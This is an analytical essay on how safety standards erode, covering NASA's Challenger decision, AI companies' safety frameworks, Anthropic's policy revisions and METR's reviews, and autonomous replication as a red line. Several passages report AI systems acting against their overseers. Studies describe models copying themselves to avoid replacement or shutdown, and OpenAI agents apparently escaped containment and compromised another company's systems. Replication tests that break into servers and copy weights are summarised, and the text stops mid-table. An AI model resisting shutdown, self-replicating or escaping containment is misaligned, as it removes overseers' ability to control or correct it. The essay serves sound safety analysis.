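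The team attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of feeling guilty. A student who has excused a 25-cent lie can use the same excuse for a larger one. Cheating fell when participants thought beforehand about outcomes they wanted to avoid, which suggests that the escalation is not inevitable. However, the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 24 students.

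A gradual approach does not always make wrongdoing easier. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already committed minor ones. In one experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the chance came suddenly, according to Jacobs in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. Perhaps people can dismiss a single large bribe as an exception, but a series of small ones forces them to see themselves as corrupt.

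Repetition may matter more than gradualness. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) showed 36 students boxes of dots and asked which side held more. In the paid round, "right" earned 5 cents and "left" earned half a cent, whether or not the answer was true. By the end, 19 of the 36 were answering "right" every time. On average, these students switched to constant cheating around the 41st of 100 trials. After the switch, their average response time on boxes with more dots on the left, where "right" was a lie, fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds. They seem to have stopped considering the honest answer, much as officials in Kutz's account of dying norms eventually stop mentioning the norm.

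Dan Ariely has faced allegations, which he denies, of data fraud in earlier work, but the data from this study's dots experiments are public. The stakes were a few cents, and nobody in the room was responsible for stopping the cheating.

None of this later work replaces Gino and Bazerman's claimed finding that a watchdog objects less when misconduct grows slowly. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin, bears more directly on why objections stop. Shortly before the 2016 American election, the researchers offered people in strongly Republican states a small payment to authorize a donation to an anti-immigration group. Among those who expected their choice to stay private, 54% accepted, compared with 34% of those who thought a researcher might contact them about it. The gap disappeared when the researchers first told people that Donald Trump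 was certain to win their state. After his victory, it disappeared even without that message.

People's private willingness had not grown much, but their sense of what they could do in front of others had changed. An election result is a loud and sudden signal, so the study doesn't show that small steps have the same effect. But a breach that nobody protests is also evidence of what others will tolerate.

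### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The strongest evidence that watchdogs themselves adapt comes from NASA. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she identified a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to treat a breach of its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

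Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint of the booster. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them under the original design. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one, which meant the joint had failed by their own standard. They studied the damage, found a plausible cause, and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal. They then accepted the risk of erosion within that range. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with the range they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment.

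The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this reasoning was backwards. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the gas burned about three times deeper into it than on one earlier flight, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the design did not allow for any burning. Feynman compared the argument to a player of Russian roulette who takes comfort from having survived the first shot.

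The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait because the forecast was below freezing and cold might stiffen the rings. They lost the argument. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the burden of proof had by then reversed. Engineers once had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but now anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The commission later pointed out that all four flights with the coldest joints had suffered ring damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. The engineers' charts had left out the undamaged flights, which made this pattern hard to see.

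NASA's managers followed the agency's procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Vaughan rejected the popular view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Their good faith distinguishes her case from the torture memos, whose authors set out to find what they could still allow under a prohibition. It also makes the problem harder to fix, since a rule requiring NASA to complete the safety review would have changed nothing, because NASA did complete it.

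### Whether AI developers are drifting the same way

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier AI companies are in the same position as NASA before 1986. They take four mechanisms from the literature on Vaughan's idea and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They then look for each mechanism in AI development, where some match better than others.

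Production pressure means that deadlines or competition make it harder to be cautious. Boeing modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one because Airbus had announced a rival. It added software that pushed the nose down in rare situations, then gave the software more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable. Few people would deny that AI companies face comparable pressure. The paper makes the stronger claim that the burden of proof has already shifted "in a manner structurally identical" to NASA's. Three of the four works it cites for this date from 2014 to 2018, before most of the products in question existed, so they can explain why a race might have this effect but cannot document that it did.

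False assurance is the habit of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. In AI, each model released without a catastrophe could lower the demands on the next, even though the next is more capable and may fail in new ways. This is plausible, and it is the closest parallel to the O-rings. But AI development is no longer free of serious incidents. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents broke out of containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's live systems. A company can learn from such an event by tightening its rules, but if it classifies the event as a known risk, it repeats what NASA did with the O-rings.

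Information can also get lost inside an organization without anybody hiding it, because different people do different jobs. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and what they knew never reached anyone who could act on it. As evidence of the same problem in AI, the paper cites researchers such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized its priorities. Their testimony is valuable because outsiders see so little, but it comes from people unhappy enough to leave, and contented colleagues rarely comment publicly.

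The erosion of independent oversight is the mechanism that fits AI least well. In the Boeing case, the Federal Aviation Administration had come to rely on the manufacturer's own employees for much of its safety analysis, and the agency's managers overruled its own engineers. AI developers likewise write, run and enforce most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them. That is a serious weakness, but independent oversight of AI is mostly absent rather than eroded.

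A larger problem is that all three of the paper's cases ended in disaster. They were chosen because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. Organizations that cut the same corners without a disaster, or noticed the drift and corrected it, leave no such record. The paper acknowledges that its cases show how the mechanisms work, not "how often they end in failure". It also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. This suggests that the pattern is real, but if it occurs nearly everywhere, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that the company is heading for a catastrophe.

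The most useful part of the paper may be a test that it proposes but does not carry out. When a company revises its safety policy, the change could reflect learning or normalization. Learning should lead to revisions that follow new information about safety and make thresholds clearer or stricter, while normalization should lead to revisions that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. Under this test, a marginal-risk rule, which judges a model by the risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose, would count as evidence of normalization. The two explanations will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because a rival's release can also provide information about what is safe. Someone could still run the test, since the policies are public and dated.

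### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI bears on whether warnings get passed on. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

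The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

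The researchers say OpenAI punished people for using one of the few channels that carry safety information out of the company, while OpenAI says it enforced a confidentiality rule that any firm with valuable secrets would have. The public evidence does not settle which is right. It would help to know what the researchers shared, whether the policy clearly covered it, and whether OpenAI has treated staff who passed on comparable information for commercial reasons the same way.

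Even if OpenAI is right about the rule, its remaining researchers may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator, especially if they can't tell what the rule allows. The Thiokol engineers could at least make their case the night before the launch. But the dismissals were not a small step, and they drew national news coverage within days, which is some evidence that outsiders still expect safety staff to be able to speak.

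### Whether AI offers a natural line

Schelling's remedy depends on finding a conspicuous place to stop, and a serious objection is that AI doesn't have one. A nuclear weapon either explodes or doesn't, whereas the abilities of AI models grow through many modest improvements. They also grow unevenly, so a model may write expert code while failing at something a novice could do. If a limit is set at 70% on some test, it is hard to explain why 71% would be much worse. On this view, a capability threshold is as arbitrary as stopping at step four of ten, and the people who have to enforce it will always have a reason to wait for the next model.

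In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen staff members. It asked them whether three months of further work could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, and five called it likely or already possible. Anthropic went back to those five, though apparently not to the eleven, and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model had reached the threshold.

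The answer may well have been correct, but the procedure gave a second review to "yes" but not to "no", a mild version of the reversed burden of proof at NASA. To its credit, the company published the details and warned that such judgements would become "substantially more ambiguous".

An arbitrary line can still be a good one if everyone knows where it is and has a reason to keep it. Most countries let people vote at eighteen, even though nobody matures overnight on that birthday. AI red lines are harder to keep. Age is easy to verify and nobody gains much from moving the voting age, but a company can gain a great deal by redesigning a test or deciding that an old one no longer measures anything important.

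A better reply is to draw the line around an act. Capability may grow continuously, but a government either gives an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and a company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them. An act has a date and a person who decided on it, and outsiders can often tell whether it has happened without agreeing on what a test score means. A capability threshold can then trigger a rule about conduct, such as one that bars the company from releasing a model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it.

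Prohibited acts can also be divided into small steps. A company might give a dangerous model to ten trusted partners, then to a thousand customers, without ever publishing it. An officer who has only thirty seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation still has formal control of the weapon. Some early proposals for red lines would have stopped AI systems from acting independently online, but agents that browse the web and run code are now ordinary products, and the debate is now about which permissions they should have. That limit was very hard to maintain because each extra permission was useful to the customer and harmless in most cases. Giving AI systems nuclear launch authority is a better candidate for a total ban, because a government gains little from handing over a small part of that authority and even the first step looks alarming.

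## How company safety thresholds became conditional on rivals

Most of the red lines that AI companies set for themselves are capability thresholds published in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's 2026 commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI.

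Under a safety framework, a company first sets a threshold, which is a level of ability it considers dangerous, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. It then tests new models to see how close they come to the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards working, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training it.

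The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with giving people throughout the company a reason to finish the safeguards on time, since a halt could follow if they didn't. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, a set of protections mainly against chemical and biological misuse, although it wasn't certain that its models had passed the threshold. It treated doubt as a reason for caution, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove in 1986 that a launch was unsafe.

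### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But even this version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rival was clearly a bad actor and was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

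The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause for a binding promise and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

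Anthropic also relaxed some smaller rules after missing them. It reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold scaling margin the policy required between current models and a threshold. The second version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic argued that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but in each case it changed the rule to fit what it was already doing.

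On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table with two lists of safeguards. One list contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, including keeping the ASL-3 protections. The other contains measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Only the industry list now includes security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves and a "strong argument" that the most powerful models will not cause a catastrophe.

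Williams and Freund observe that before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not remove any protection already in use.

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to holding back a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match those competitors' precautions before it goes ahead.

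Ordinary competition falls between these two situations. If one careless rival is close behind, neither duty to delay applies. Even careful rivals may not be able to prove that they are careful. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its precautions. The probability that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, sometimes making it stricter. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now covers less extreme damage, comparable to COVID-19 instead of far beyond it, but a model meets it only if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.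 In July Anthropic restricted the unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the material. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

### What other companies wrote about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a clause on rivals, with more conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

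Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. The company recommends its safeguards for the industry as a whole and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

Meta built the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Once a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, so the threshold can stop applying without any change to the model or announcement from Meta. OpenAI's version is harder to weaken unnoticed because the company has to say publicly that it is lowering its safeguards.

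### How 10% at a time adds up

All these clauses draw on marginal risk, the risk that a company's model adds to what rival models already pose. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together create 100 units of risk. If one company withdraws its model, nearly all its users switch to another and total risk falls only to 98, so the company can truthfully say that its model adds just 2 units.

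All five companies can say the same. Their contributions add up to 10 units, and no company counts the other 90. Yet the companies could remove all 100 by withdrawing their models together.

A marginal-risk rule causes a different problem when companies apply it to one release after another. Imagine that a company may release any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. The first release raises the risk from 1 to 1.1. The next company measures from 1.1, so it can go up to 1.21. After *n* releases that use the full allowance, the risk is 1.1ⁿ times what it was at the start. An absolute cap set at twice the starting risk works differently:

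| Release | Risk under the 10% rule | Under a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Allowed |
| 5 | 1.61 | Allowed |
| 7 | 1.95 | Allowed |
| 8 | 2.14 | Refused |
| 10 | 2.59 | Refused |
| 20 | 6.73 | Refused |

After twenty releases the risk has multiplied by about 6.7, although no release exceeded the previous maximum by more than 10%. If the original models carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the latest carry a chance of about 1 in 150. The cap is measured from a fixed point, so it stops the eighth release even though that step is no larger than the seventh.

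No company has adopted a 10% allowance, and not every release would use all of it. Better safeguards can also make a new model less risky than an old one. But under such a rule, risk can build up even if every company acts in good faith, and some realistic complications make the problem worse. If a reckless company releases a model with three times the starting risk, the allowance would let the next developer go to 3.3 times. If a company publishes a model's weights, the baseline may never come down, because nobody can recall them. Even under a rule that permits no increase, risk can drift upward if the tests cannot detect a 10% difference.

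One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed baseline. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is whether a model can replace experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't affect the comparison.

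An absolute cap binds only the companies that accept it. If four of the five companies in the earlier example ignore the cap, the fifth can obey it and reduce total risk by only 2%. A cap protects people only if it covers all the companies, whereas a marginal-risk rule lets each company carry on while it waits for the others.

Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of marginal-risk arguments. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its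 own contribution is small. Readers should therefore at least be able to see total risk rising, though the policy sets no maximum for it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that one company cannot solve a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

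Anthropic also found thresholds harder to use than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and other developers, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened its case, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

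Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to keep finding that its models fell just short of a threshold, since declaring one crossed could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. The one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. Lighter consequences make it easier for a company to be honest about where it stands, but they also mean that an honest answer changes less.

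These arguments would be stronger if a rival had already forced the choice. Anthropic loosened its commitments in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, but it wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's rewrite looks mostly like normalization under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed for telling it apart from learning, because the company explained the change by pointing to competitors and withdrew its strictest promise. But the company did learn from experience that biological tests are hard to interpret. It also made the change openly, while NASA drifted without realizing it.

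### GovAI's verdict and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing signal that the company thought the danger was real, because pausing is costly. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release will not have the same effect.

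They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote would have let it avoid pausing. Keeping the promise and then using the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest change, especially as it came with a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should push harder for regulation if regulation is the only solution.

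Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was making commitments it could not back out of.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical article from the newsletter Tech Trenches in June 2026, calls the pause the only commitment in Anthropic's original policy that actually bound the company. That overlooks the exception for rivals, but in 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, so it was reasonable to trust the promise then.

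A further problem with judging companies against one another is that the best of them may still be inadequate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts use public documents and companies' questionnaire answers to give letter grades in six areas. In both editions published in 2025, no company received an overall grade above C+, and none received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The grades reflect the judgement of a small panel and favour companies that publish a lot, but they show how a developer can lead the field and still fall far short of an absolute standard.

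### Calls to slow down together

In 2026 several AI leaders said they favoured slowing AI development if everyone did so. Early in the year, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, according to Semafor. By June, Anthropic had warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building, and Tech Trenches complained that the warning came just after the company had raised money and filed to go public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September.

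In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-offering filing that Anthropic would, on its own, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would otherwise slow down only with the rest of the industry. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI.

A company that makes a conditional offer to stop gives up little until the condition is met, so the offer is weak evidence of restraint. Such offers can still work when two companies each promise to stop if the other does and each can check that the other has, because both promises can then take effect together. If neither can check, both may carry on even though they sincerely want to stop. A company that means its offer should therefore be willing to say exactly what would satisfy the condition and to let outsiders verify its own conduct.

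### The threshold for AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its most important thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The danger is that every other risk could then arrive faster than people can test for it or prepare. Anthropic had changed the threshold several times before reaching it:

| Version | What counted as meeting the threshold | What the company had to do |
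|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | No separate threshold for AI research | Nothing specific |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower level | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), upper level | A model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Have security that could stop state-backed thieves, at a minimum |
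| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its own safety goals |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI doubles the pace of progress, or Anthropic expects it to | Pursue its own safety goals |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that level. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but the company had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, partly to avoid relying on a subjective judgement about whether they had reached the level.

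Version 3.0 did not make clear whether fitting two years of progress into one meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities. In April Anthropic said it meant capabilities, and the policy now gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and fitting two such years into one makes it about 81-fold.

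Anthropic presented this mainly as a clarification, but the two readings differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Computing power also contributes to progress, so to double the overall pace through better algorithms alone, AI would have to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Those improvements require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of research work has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Under the productivity reading, doubling the amount of research work would have been enough to cross the threshold.

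In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. It would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes, because that trend might not lead to further acceleration. The version now in force also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But it is broader in one respect, because Anthropic can now act when it expects the doubling, before it happens.

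### What METR found

METR, the outside evaluator, had been sceptical of Anthropic's assessments for some time. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the report's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Describing that as "less than 2" was accurate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to a factor of two.

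METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

The same day, METR published a broader study of the company. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line, though the low end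 of the range leaves room for doubt.

Outsiders have not seen enough of the evidence to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason when the danger is acceleration itself, but the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR. Anthropic did give METR unusually wide access and let it publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome ones.

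### What the crossing triggered

On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Two days after the amendment, he found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects.

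Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and regular checks on its models' behavior. It must also find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and report its progress to an external reviewer. None of these commitments requires it to stop or slow AI development. Much of the work was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security research by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its goal for testing its safeguards in October, before it declared the threshold met.

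The 2025 policy would have required more from Anthropic, including security against state-backed thieves before it could go on at the upper level. Without that security, the company would have had to pause or publicly invoke its exception for rivals. Either choice would have drawn far more attention than a paragraph in a share prospectus. But the old threshold depended on what a model could do, and Anthropic says that no released model has reached even the new threshold. It might therefore have declared nothing in November under the old rules, especially if a declaration could have forced it to pause.

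That possibility is the best evidence for the rewrite. In August, Mowshowitz, the critic quoted above, had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met earlier than its released models required, though it had also made that declaration much less burdensome.

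The distinction between a model and a trend creates a loophole. The remaining duties to delay and the requirement for a full external review of heavily redacted reports apply to "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects to happen, it can argue that it has no such model yet. The duty that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not rewritten the threshold in the first three weeks after meeting it.

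## Autonomous replication as a red line

Anthropic still has a threshold for AI research, which it has rewritten several times, but it has dropped its trigger for autonomous replication. An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated this ability as a reason for stricter precautions, but by the end of February 2026 neither company's framework did. Over the same period, the best models went from failing at the whole task to completing an easy version of it most of the time.

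### Why replication looked like a good place for a line

A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but once copies are running on other people's machines in several countries, someone has to find and disable every one, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade.

The worry about self-replicating AI is older than language models. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce itself. In 2017, thousands of researchers and executives, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which warned about AI systems that can copy and improve themselves. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*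 and add that international statements on AI safety commonly list self-replication among a few red lines. The Global Call also gives it as an example.

AI companies also wrote autonomous replication into their policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy made it a trigger for ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, classed a model that could replicate with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. In 2024 the evaluator METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat.

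Replication has some practical advantages as a red line. It is easier to define than "power-seeking". The line also faces much less of the commercial pressure that wore down early limits on AI agents, because hardly any customer wants a product that copies itself onto other people's computers.

Developers have a commercial incentive to improve the skills that autonomous replication requires, even if they have little incentive to build replication itself. Customers pay for models that can move large files, install software and set up a server, and security firms pay for models that can find flaws in servers. A developer that improves these skills for ordinary reasons also brings its model closer to being able to replicate.

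### Whether a model can and whether it would

A model that can copy itself might never try to. Air and colleagues measured only ability, but they summarize two studies of inclination. In one, from 2025, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure with access to a computing cluster. In the other, from 2024, advanced models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that someone planned to replace them. Pan and colleagues also saw cases where a system working on an unrelated task noticed signs of a coming shutdown and copied itself without being told to. Researchers built all these situations to see whether the behaviour would appear, so the results are poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

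A red line on the ability to self-replicate rules out even a model that could copy itself but never would, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans stockpiles that a government never intends to use. The argument for such a strict rule is that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model with this ability would use it.

The ability to replicate also consists of several skills. An AI system that spreads by hacking has to break into a computer, transfer its weights and the software that lets it act, and start the copy running. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting the model up on new hardware, and persisting there. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families.

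If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, a single attempt succeeds only about 7% of the time, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. RepliBench also scored the skills separately, but a model has to complete every stage in one run to replicate. With four stages and a 50% chance at each, it would succeed about 6% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it would succeed about 66% of the time. A model can therefore look harmless on the whole task until shortly before it becomes good at it, which is a reason to test the components as well.

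### What the replication tests found

Google and OpenAI tested their own models on component tasks of autonomous replication between April 2024 and February 2025, and reported that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought this too optimistic. They gave 32 systems, each built on a different open-weight model, ten chances each to make a separate running copy of themselves, and 11 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The models they tested ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards.

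The two sides were partly measuring different things. Fudan's definition of replication assumes that the system already has access to the target machine, so its successful systems showed that they could copy themselves, but not that they could gain access to a new computer.

Air and colleagues added the missing stage. In their experiments, each model had to break into a practice server and leave a working copy of a model there. The table shows some of the results.

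| Model | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Success rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 36 | 6% |
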